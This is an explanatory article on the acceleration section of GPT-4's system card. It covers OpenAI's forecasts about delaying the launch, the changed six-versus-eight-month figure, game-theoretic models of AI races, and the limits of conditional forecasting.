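# Acceleration risk and the forecasts on delaying GPT-4's launch

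## What GPT-4's system card says about acceleration

The AI company OpenAI launched its large language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. With it, OpenAI published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards it applied. Most of the card covers harm that GPT-4 might do or help someone to do, but Section 2.12, "Acceleration", covers the launch's effect on other AI developers. OpenAI wrote that releasing a model like GPT-4 could feed a race in which developers move faster and take less care. It had recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect that race. They predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the launch more quietly.

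The system card's section on acceleration is three paragraphs long, with a few footnotes. OpenAI has not published the forecasts, the questions it asked or the forecasters' names, so almost all later arguments about the episode are based on the wording of those paragraphs.

### The model and its launch

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and added a commercial arm in 2019, with Microsoft as its main investor. GPT-3, released in 2020, was its first model that outside programmers could pay to use. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, the company then spent two years rebuilding its training software, designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and trained GPT-3.5 as a trial run of the system. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 on the same system. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, and it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam,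 while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022. It released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March 2023, but some people had already used the model without knowing. Commenters in *GPT-4*, a thread about the launch on the internet forum LessWrong, remarked that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on it.

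Developers train a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour, largely by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. OpenAI most likely used "finished training" to mean that pre-training ended in August, since it kept changing the model before the March release. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether earlier versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. OpenAI noted in the card that the version it released solved problems better and could handle longer texts than the versions the group had tested.

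Much of the work in those months aimed to make GPT-4 safer. OpenAI had more than 50 specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, try to draw harmful output from the model, and used their findings in training. It also used a copy of GPT-4 to score answers to sensitive requests, so that training would push the model to refuse forbidden requests but not harmless ones. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. The work also drew on lessons from ChatGPT, so at least part of it took place after ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

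### The system card as a document

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) presents the model's test results and includes the system card at the end. OpenAI also issued the card separately, as a 60-page document. In the 98-page report it starts on page 39, and one reader in the *GPT-4* thread called the duplication "pretty confusing". The report contains nothing about the model's size, the hardware or the training method. OpenAI said it left these out because of safety and "the competitive landscape", so competition between developers, one of the document's subjects, also affected what it disclosed.

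In the card's first footnote, OpenAI credits earlier "model cards", short standard summaries of a single trained model. A system card also covers the rules of use, the limits on access, and the monitoring for abuse. The format was descriptive in 2023, but OpenAI later added decision rules. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a scorecard under which the company could release only models whose risk rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. GPT-4's card had no scorecard or threshold, and nothing in it committed OpenAI to act on the forecasters' predictions.

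### Section 2.12, sentence by sentence

Acceleration comes near the end of the system card's long list of safety challenges, after false statements, harmful content, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and the effects on jobs. Achiam and colleagues open the section by saying that OpenAI had been concerned about how building and releasing leading systems could affect AI research and development as a whole. A footnote quotes OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles. In the charter, OpenAI worried that the last stretch of work towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". By citing the charter, OpenAI presented acceleration as an old concern that GPT-4 had raised again.

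OpenAI was particularly worried about "racing dynamics", in which developers speed up or take less care for fear that others will overtake them. Such racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. The company called these dangers together "acceleration risk".

OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was "one of the reasons" it spent months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement before the launch. The number of months differs between versions of the text. OpenAI did not say that it had held back a finished model to slow a race. It also did not say how much of that time was due to acceleration risk rather than its other reasons, of which making the model safer to use was presumably the largest. The statement therefore does not establish either that OpenAI deliberately delayed the launch or that the concern made no difference.

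OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to GPT-4's release, such as its timing, communication strategy or method of commercialisation, might affect acceleration risk. According to a footnote in the system card, OpenAI judged expertise by a person's measured record in forecasting competitions, so the forecasters did not need to know the AI industry. They worked with "concrete indicators" of the risk, meaning observable things that stand in for the race itself, which nobody can measure directly. OpenAI did not list the indicators it used, but a rival's release date could be one.

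The system card reports the result in a single sentence. Forecasters predicted that "several things" would reduce acceleration, including delaying the deployment by a further six months and using a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The six months would have been added to the time already spent, but the card does not give the date from which they would have run. The sentence also does not name the other measures, or show how large any of the reductions would have been or whether the forecasters agreed with one another. OpenAI had also asked about the method of commercialisation. It went on to sell GPT-4 through a monthly subscription and, to programmers, at a price per unit of text, but it reported no forecast about either.

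After the two predictions, OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent deployments that the effectiveness of keeping publicity low to reduce acceleration "can be limited", particularly when a release gives people new abilities that are easy to try. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT, released three and a half months earlier, is the obvious candidate. OpenAI gave no reason to doubt that a six-month delay would work, and it did not explain why it launched in March anyway.

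According to the second paragraph, OpenAI also evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and the structural factors that intensify acceleration. It concluded that the model's international impact would most likely come through greater demand for competing products in other countries. This is also a kind of forecast, but the card attributes it to OpenAI's own analysis and does not mention the recruited forecasters in connection with it.

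The company then named four items from what it called a lengthy list of accelerants: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, tacit knowledge passed between scientists (know-how that seldom gets into papers), and existing export control agreements. The card doesn't explain how any of the four would cause acceleration. Governments usually adopt export controls to slow a rival down, but the company may have thought that a country which cannot buy advanced chips has more reason to develop its own. All four are background conditions that one company could hardly change by choosing a different launch date.

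OpenAI acknowledges at the end of the section that its approach to forecasting acceleration was "still experimental" and that it was working on more reliable estimates. This is a reason to treat the two reported predictions as tentative, and it would have applied equally if the forecasters had found that an immediate launch did no harm.

OpenAI chose to disclose much more in other parts of the card. It named the Alignment Research Center as an outside tester, described what access the group had and had not received, reported that the versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves, and listed the experiments still to do. The group also published its own account. Sceptical readers could therefore point to a specific weakness, and several in the *GPT-4* thread objected that the testers had been unable to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further for the task. Readers of Section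 2.12 cannot criticise the choice of indicators or the wording of the questions, because they have never seen them.

### Eight months or six

The stated length of the safety work changed after publication. In March 2023, a commenter in the *GPT-4* thread copied section 2.12 from the technical report, and in that copy OpenAI had spent "eight months" on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In the latest version of the report by Achiam and colleagues, the same sentence has "six months", and a new footnote explains that some of the safety work, such as testing earlier versions of the model, had begun before that. The added footnote moved the note defining expert forecasters from number 25 to 26.

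The wording changed at some point between the launch and 4 March 2024. OpenAI posted the report to the preprint server arXiv on 15 March 2023 and replaced it five times, on 16 March, 27 March and 19 December 2023 and on 1 and 4 March 2024. The public comment on the arXiv listing mentions an updated list of authors, corrected names and an added citation, but not the number of months. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the revision.

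The six-month figure had already appeared in OpenAI's launch post, where the company wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) copied that sentence onto his blog the same day, so the post had this wording from the start. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), also gives six months. On 14 March, OpenAI had therefore published two figures, for activities it described in slightly different terms, and the revision made the card match the post.

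Neither eight months nor six matches the calendar exactly. In the card, OpenAI dated its work on the model and the deployment plan from early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch on 14 March. Eight months before the launch was mid-July, when training had not yet finished, and six months before was mid-September. The later text is consistent with these dates because its added footnote allows for work outside the six months. But the revised section 2.12 is easy to misread, because it now contains two six-month periods a few lines apart, one of work that OpenAI had done and one of additional waiting that the forecasters considered but that did not happen.

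### The staff behind the work

Achiam and colleagues list four people under "Acceleration forecasting" in the technical report's credits: Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. The credit shows that they worked on the exercise at OpenAI, but not that they made the forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it had recruited forecasters for that, and it did not name them.

This confusion is easy to make with Kokotajlo because he has since become well known for his own forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him to its policy team about a year after he wrote a blog post predicting the course of AI up to 2026, and limited how far he could speculate in public while he worked there. He left in a bitter split in 2024. He writes on his LessWrong profile, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he quit because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly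 around the time of artificial general intelligence. He does not mention the GPT-4 forecasts there, and it would be a stretch to read his departure as a comment on them.

Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studied the effects of artificial general intelligence on international security and global stability, according to her Lawfare contributor page. That work is close to the subject of the card's second paragraph, but the credits do not record which of the four did what. None of the four appears to have published an account of how OpenAI chose the forecasters, what it asked them or what it did with the answers.

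## What acceleration risk is and how a race lowers safety

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* divides acceleration risk into lower safety standards, bad norms and shorter AI timelines (the time until AI reaches a given level of capability). As background, a footnote cites a 2013 technical report with a mathematical model of an AI race. The model clearly shows why a developer that fears a rival might take less care. It is much less relevant to norms and timelines, and nothing in it represents a launch date.

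### Three dangers under one name

A safety standard is what a developer requires of itself before a release, such as a certain number of weeks of outside testing. Competition can lower these standards without speeding up releases. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model in June. Each fears losing customers to the other, so each secretly moves half its safety testers to product work. Both models still come out in June, but with less testing. Powerful AI arrives no sooner, and other developers can't copy the lower standards because they don't know about them.

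Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* describes a possible real case of a race lowering safety. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it lasted six months for GPT-4, while some testers of o3, a later model, had less than a week. That looks like a lower standard, although faster testing methods might explain some of the difference.

Norms are shared expectations about how developers behave, and a bad norm can spread without making any model less safe. For example, a leading company might test as thoroughly as ever but stop publishing the results. If other companies did the same, their models would be no less safe, but outsiders could no longer check them. According to Architecture & Governance, OpenAI later released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not "cutting edge". GPT-4.1 may have been tested enough, but the decision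 gave other companies a precedent for publishing less.

Timelines can also shorten without a change in safety practices. If a successful launch persuaded investors to double their funding of every AI developer, the developers could buy more chips while keeping their testing and publication habits the same. AI might then reach a dangerous capability in, say, 2030 instead of 2033. The harm would be that safety researchers and lawmakers had three fewer years to prepare.

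In practice the three dangers probably tend to occur together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple picture from Carlsmith, in which technical safety research extends the range of capability that people can handle safely, while general AI research pushes the frontier of capability forward. Fierce competition makes the frontier advance faster and draws people and computing away from safety research, so the safe range grows more slowly even though it needs to grow faster to keep up.

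It still helps to separate the dangers, because each needs its own evidence. A rival's release date can be evidence that timelines have shortened, but it does not show whether the rival tested less. OpenAI wrote that it asked its forecasters about indicators of "acceleration risk", then reported which measures the forecasters thought would reduce "acceleration". This does not make clear whether the predictions covered standards and norms.

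### Competition, and AI that speeds up research

Competition becomes a race when being first is so valuable that taking care puts a company at a disadvantage. A company that responds to GPT-4 with a cheaper model, or one that translates better, is competing with OpenAI, but that alone isn't acceleration risk in OpenAI's sense. Competition can even raise safety where customers care about it, as with airlines and cars.

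*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, and all end up in roughly the same relative positions. If they had all slowed down equally, none would have lost its place, but no company can get that outcome by slowing down alone.

A developer without rivals might also move too fast, because it is impatient for revenue or ignores harm that would mostly fall on other people. Economists call these two motives discounting and an externality, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates them from the contest between firms. Removing the race would not necessarily have removed OpenAI's other reasons to launch GPT-4 early.

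OpenAI also used "acceleration" in another sense in section 2.11 of the card, on economic impacts, where it wrote that AI might plausibly speed up technological development in general, "especially the development of better AI systems". A programmer who uses GPT-4 to write training software faster contributes to this whether or not anyone fears being overtaken. OpenAI referred readers to the section on acceleration for a discussion of the idea, but that section covers only racing. A later launch would have postponed this kind of help as well as any effect on rivals, so a forecaster who expected a delay to reduce acceleration could have had either in mind, unless the questions distinguished between the two.

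### The 2013 model

The technical report in the footnote is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. It models several teams competing to build the first AI, which the researchers assume will be very powerful. Each team has a fixed capability, a number that measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

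Once a team has won, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. The variable *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

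The simplest case to work through is the one in which everybody knows everybody's capability. Let the leading team be ahead of the second by a lead *d*, and suppose that it chooses safety *s*. The second team has two options:

- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must choose a safety level below *s* − *d*, so its expected payoff is at most just under *s* − *d*.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the second team, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

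Undercutting is worthwhile when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *se* > *d*, or *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e* without being undercut, capped at 1, which is complete safety. It has no reason to go lower, since it would win anyway and would only make its own AI more likely to fail.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain it in only a couple of sentences. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a limiting case of a more general model. The paper also gives the second team's choice of safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. This puts the two teams level, so the leader cannot add any more precautions without losing.

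For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.2. It does better by letting the leader win, which gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the second team could have won with a level just under 0.4, for a payoff just under 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

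If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With the original lead of 0.2 but an enmity of only 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. These numbers illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate real risk, since nobody has measured enmity or capability on such a scale.

In all these examples the leader still wins, but it takes less care because of what the second team could do. A rival can therefore make a developer more reckless without ever overtaking it. In the formula, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, so the formula alone can't justify delaying a launch. It would predict less safety if releasing GPT-4 helped rivals catch up, for example by showing them what was possible, but also if waiting let them catch up. Determining which of these applied in 2023 requires evidence about the AI industry.

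*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, to see whether the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race mattered most. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team that knows it is far behind has no reason to cut corners, because doing so won't win it the race. Human players seem less resigned, which suggests that a large lead may protect safety less than the formula implies.

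### More teams and more information

The 2013 report also covers two cases in which teams know less. In the first, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In the second, no team knows even its own, which the researchers thought resembled AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. To compare the cases, they assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little, but when μ is low, a team can easily make up for low capability by skimping on safety.

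The table gives the average chance of disaster for a few settings, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. When capabilities are public, the best two teams are likely to be closer together if there are more teams, and a small lead means low safety. The report's one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

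The paper's best-known conclusion, stated in its abstract, is that the danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities and about their own. The detailed results are less sweeping. Complete ignorance is always safest, but the last row of the table shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. The danger comes from a close second team when capabilities are public, and from a weak winner who didn't know the others were also weak when capabilities are private.

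Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify the conclusion further by adding luck. The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but in theirs it only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" small advantages are. If luck plays a large part, cutting safety doesn't raise the chance of winning much, and public information is safer than private. Private information is safer only when small advantages are very decisive.

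Their historical cases also point in both directions. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own into orbit four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength without proving it. American planners believed they were behind, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

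*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) goes against the 2013 conclusion more directly. It models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Each firm can slow down as long as it sees the other doing so. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms' newest systems stay hidden until release, because a firm can secretly build a lead before its rival can respond. The longer the gap between development and release, the more tempting this is.

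OpenAI had such a gap with GPT-4, which it finished training about seven months before launching it under that name. Fudenberg and Koh study a gap that is the same for both firms, so their result doesn't show that waiting another six months would have made matters worse. It does identify a possible downside of waiting quietly that the paper in OpenAI's footnote can't represent.

### What the model leaves out

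The 2013 model has no launch dates. Each team picks a safety level once, and then the race is over. A six-month delay could correspond to a rise in safety, if the developer used the time for more testing, or to a loss of capability relative to rivals. It might have no counterpart in the model if the developer just left a finished system unused. The model also has no measure of how soon AI arrives, so it covers only one of OpenAI's three dangers, the fall in safety standards.

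The model also leaves out publicity. Its closest equivalent is the information that teams have about one another, but a heavily publicized launch can also attract customers and investors, and make a rival's managers feel that they have to respond. The model fixes the teams' number, capabilities and enmity before the race begins, and a launch might change any of them.

The 2013 model leaves out learning from use, which may be its most important omission for a company with OpenAI's policy. The model assumes a single AI that either works or causes a disaster. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued that releasing less powerful systems along the way would help to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". If the release of one model teaches developers and the public how to handle the next, an early launch could lower the risk later on. But in the same post,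 OpenAI lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that might one day lead it to change its plans for continuous deployment.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, adds some of the missing timing by examining when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up with the leader. This model is closer to OpenAI's decision than the 2013 model is, because waiting has a benefit as well as a drawback.

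Another simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Several companies now release powerful models within months of one another, so the loser's carelessness matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which both sides affect overall safety, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's choices affect it. This is because safety is then a shared good, so each side has less reason to contribute to it.

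Researchers also disagree about whether greater danger slows a race down. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, but permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high enough, because a firm that could lose all its future profits has reason to hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe would be. A shared catastrophe hurts a player just as much when a rival causes it, so the damage cancels out when the player compares racing with holding back.

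Much of the disagreement is about whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. A firm gains a lot of safety by stopping if its rival will stop too, but little if the rival will go ahead regardless. The 2013 paper supports OpenAI's general claim that racing can lower safety, but neither it nor the later papers that build on it can establish how much one launch in March 2023 would have contributed to that effect.

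Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They listed possible refinements, including uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time, but thought the simple version could still give useful insights. Their practical advice mostly concerned enmity and the number of teams. They suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects, and OpenAI made a similar promise five years later.

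### The Charter's clause on competitive races

In the charter passage quoted in the card's footnote, OpenAI expressed worry about racing and pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

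In the terms of the 2013 model, this is a promise to behave as if enmity were zero. A team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut safety to overtake the leader, so the leader can choose complete safety even with a tiny lead. The promise works only if the leader believes it, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a project deserved its help. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because advocating for safety would not be enough. The charter therefore gave the company a reason to keep up with its rivals until the promise took effect.

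That moment had not come by March 2023. The clause required another project to be close to artificial general intelligence and ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI had not identified one. Nor did OpenAI regard GPT-4 as artificial general intelligence. In January 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lower expectations of the coming model by saying, "We don't have an actual AGI" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's planning post a month later described the clause as applying to "late-stage AGI development".

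Even if the conditions had been met, the clause would not have fit the forecasters' question well. It obliged OpenAI to help a competitor, and it did not cover how long to hold a finished model or how much to publicize one. Launching GPT-4 in March did not break it. But by quoting the passage where it did, OpenAI invited the argument that the launch went against the worry behind the clause, since a company that fears a race late in AI development has some reason not to start one early.

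*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out the company's principles in April 2026, does not include the pledge. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) described the change as OpenAI no longer being willing to step aside. The newer wording allows for a joint pause, which the charter's clause did not mention, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

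### Demand for competitors abroad

The charter and the 2013 model both describe a race between developers. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4's international impact, which pointed to greater demand for competing products abroad, also brought in states. OpenAI did not explain how this would happen, but it is easy to see how it could. People abroad see what GPT-4 can do, and those who can't get it or don't want to depend on an American company for it look for a local equivalent. That gives local developers customers and governments a reason to fund them. More teams then enter the race, and in the 2013 model more teams usually mean more danger.

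GPT-4's limits could have strengthened such demand. On the ChinaTalk podcast in March 2023, host Jordan Schneider noted that OpenAI had admitted to designing and testing its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. A government or business elsewhere might reasonably prefer a model tested in its own language.

Demand for competitors is ordinary competition until it makes somebody less careful. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Labenz and Schneider disagreed about how much of a race to expect. Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, thought OpenAI's low prices and strong position would deter all but ten or twenty organisations worldwide from building the largest models. Schneider replied that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would be among those that remained. He did not see how anyone could eliminate racing while China treated AI as a strategic technology.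 A state that sees AI this way may pay for a national model even if the model can never make a profit.

The 2013 model also gives some idea of how the four accelerants OpenAI named could affect safety. Government innovation policies can add teams to the race through subsidies. Tacit knowledge that spreads when scientists meet or change jobs can shrink the leader's advantage, and with it the precautions the leader can take without falling behind. Alliances could reduce enmity among their members while increasing it towards everyone else. Export controls might protect a lead for a while, but they may also raise enmity by making the targeted country see itself as a rival.

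A race between governments could also make the world less stable and wars between great powers more likely, as the EA Forum's *AI race* points out. OpenAI's three-part definition leaves out this danger. OpenAI had set out to study international stability but reported only a commercial effect. It did not publish an estimate of how much extra demand GPT-4 would create or in which countries, or say whether launching six months later would have changed this.

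## What the forecasters predicted and what such a prediction can show

OpenAI's forecasters predicted how changes to GPT-4's launch would affect a race among developers, which is a narrower task than judging the model's effect on the world. OpenAI published the direction of two of their predictions. Waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity. How much these predictions can be trusted depends mostly on details that OpenAI left out, and partly on how well skilled forecasters can predict anything about AI.

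### The exercise and its gaps

OpenAI did not describe how the forecasters predicted the effects of changing the launch's timing, communication strategy or method of commercialisation. The natural method is conditional forecasting, which means predicting what will happen if a stated condition holds. A forecaster might estimate the chance that Google releases a certain kind of model by a certain date if OpenAI launches GPT-4 in March, and then the chance if OpenAI waits until September. The difference between the two estimates is the predicted effect of waiting.

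OpenAI left out the names and number of the forecasters, the questions, the indicators, the forecasters' probabilities, the effect sizes and the date of the exercise. It also reported no finding about commercialisation. The forecasters may have expected the method of selling GPT-4 to make no difference, or they may have disagreed about it. OpenAI may also have left the answer out, since it named only two of the "several things" that would reduce acceleration.

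The missing effect sizes matter most. A delay would reduce acceleration whether it lowered the chance of a rival's release from 70% to 68% or from 70% to 20%, but only the larger drop would give OpenAI much reason to wait.

The date of a forecast matters because the industry changed so much in the months before the launch. A forecaster in October 2022 did not know that ChatGPT would come out in November and become a sensation. By February 2023, a forecaster could reasonably have thought that the race had already started and that GPT-4's launch date would make less difference to it.

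The number of forecasters matters because groups usually predict better than individuals. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two predictions in the system card would therefore deserve more trust if they came from thirty people than from three.

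OpenAI was much more open about another set of predictions in the same document. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company extrapolated from much smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance. Achiam and colleagues give the form of the equation they used to predict its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and plot the prediction against the result. They also report that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of programming problems in one test. Readers can therefore check these forecasts. OpenAI had a stronger reason to keep the acceleration forecasts private, because they may have contained guesses about named competitors.

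Researchers can publish conditional forecasts on a sensitive subject, however. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies and sellers of genetic material also adopted certain safeguards. The experts therefore expected the safeguards to cancel most of the added risk. Nobody can compare a six-month delay of GPT-4 with a quieter launch in this way.

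### From a forecast to advice

Suppose forecasters think there is a 70% chance that a rival will release a model comparable to GPT-4 by the end of 2023 if OpenAI launches in March, and a 55% chance if it launches in September. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's forecasters may have believed something quite different.

The forecast is that waiting would make the rival's release 15 percentage points less likely. Deciding whether OpenAI should wait also requires judging how bad that release would be and how much OpenAI and others would lose by waiting. The losses might include six months of revenue, six months of users' access to a better model, and whatever OpenAI would have learned from seeing people use it.

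Waiting is worthwhile if 0.15 times the harm from the rival's release is greater than the total loss from waiting, measured in the same units. The harm therefore has to be more than about 6.7 times the loss. Someone who thinks the harm would be ten times the loss should favour September, while someone who thinks it would be twice the loss should favour March, even if they agree completely about the forecast. If the predicted effect were only 2 points, the harm would have to be more than 50 times the loss.

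The harm is hard to estimate because a rival's release is only an indicator of it and does not show how carefully the rival tested its model. Someone has to judge how much danger the release implies, and a good record in forecasting competitions is little help with that.

OpenAI reported its forecasters' predictions but no recommendation from them. It could have believed every prediction and still launched in March because it thought the losses from waiting outweighed the benefits. It could also have given the forecasts little weight because the method was experimental. The system card does not contain the comparison of benefits and losses that would show which happened.

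### Why the two probabilities may mislead

A conditional probability describes what to expect on learning that a condition holds, which can differ from what would happen if someone deliberately made it hold. The invented forecast therefore does not prove that the delay itself would lower the rival's chances by 15 points.

Alexander (2026) uses an election to illustrate the problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasters might correctly expect a weak economy if the Democrats win, because voters tend to punish the party in power when the economy is already weak. The forecast would be accurate even if a Democratic victory did the economy no harm.

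Launch dates have the same problem. Companies often delay a product because it isn't working well, so a delay is also evidence about the product. Suppose that models like GPT-4 are either easy or hard to get working well, and that a rival has an 80% chance of releasing one by the end of the year if they are easy and a 40% chance if they are hard. Suppose also that OpenAI's launch date has no effect on the rival.

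OpenAI is more likely to launch in March if the work is easy. Say that a March launch would imply a 75% chance that it is easy, and a September launch only a 37.5% chance. The rival's chances are then:

- After a March launch: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.
- After a September launch: 0.375 × 80% + 0.625 × 40% = 55%.

These are the same probabilities as before, and a forecaster who gave them would be right. But OpenAI would not slow its rival by holding back a finished model. A September launch is associated with a slower rival only because a GPT-4 that launches late is more likely to be weak, and the rival is then likely to be struggling with the same problems.

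The rival's progress can also cause distortion. If OpenAI tends to launch early when it hears that Google is close behind, an early launch is a sign that Google is close, and waiting will again look more useful than it is. If OpenAI instead tends to wait when a race is already intensifying, for fear of making it worse, late launches will coincide with fast rivals and waiting will look less useful than it is.

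OpenAI's exercise may have suffered less from this problem than the example suggests. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If it told the forecasters how the model performed, a delay would have told them little more about the model's quality. OpenAI also wrote of "tweaking" the launch, which suggests that it wanted the forecasters to imagine changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. People can often answer such questions sensibly. But OpenAI has not published what it told the forecasters about the model, and it had good reason to be secretive about a product it had not yet announced.

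Adding more detail to the condition can reduce the problem. OpenAI could have asked what would happen if it launched in September, GPT-4 had the same test scores as in March, and Google's best unreleased model was equally advanced in both cases. Alexander notes that ten such variables, each with two possible values, would give 1,024 combinations. No human team would want to work through them all, but AI forecasting systems could. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

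The question's deadline can also make a delay appear to have an effect. By the end of December, a rival would have had nine and a half months to respond to a March launch but only three and a half to respond to one in mid-September. If the rival always takes eight months to respond, it would release its model in November after a March launch, or in May of the next year after a September launch. Waiting would then appear to have a large benefit if the question covered the period up to the end of the year, but none if it covered the eight months after GPT-4's launch, whenever that was.

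Both answers would be true. The delay would push back the rival's model by six months, lengthening AI timelines, but the rival would be just as rushed and might test its model just as little. The same beliefs about the industry could have led to a forecast of a large reduction in acceleration or of none, depending on which indicator OpenAI chose.

### Only one launch date can happen

OpenAI launched in March, so nobody can score a forecast of what would have followed a launch in September. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the invented example, the forecaster who gave 70% for the March launch would score 0.09 if the rival released its model in time and 0.49 if it did not, but the 55% for the September launch would get no score.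 Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have to refund bets that depend on a condition that wasn't met.

The score for March also doesn't measure the predicted effect of waiting. A second forecaster might have given 70% for both dates, and a third might have given 70% for March and 20% for September. All three would get the same score, although they disagree about whether a delay would matter. What rivals did after the launch can therefore test only the March forecast, and a single event tests it only weakly, because a 70% forecast allows for either outcome.

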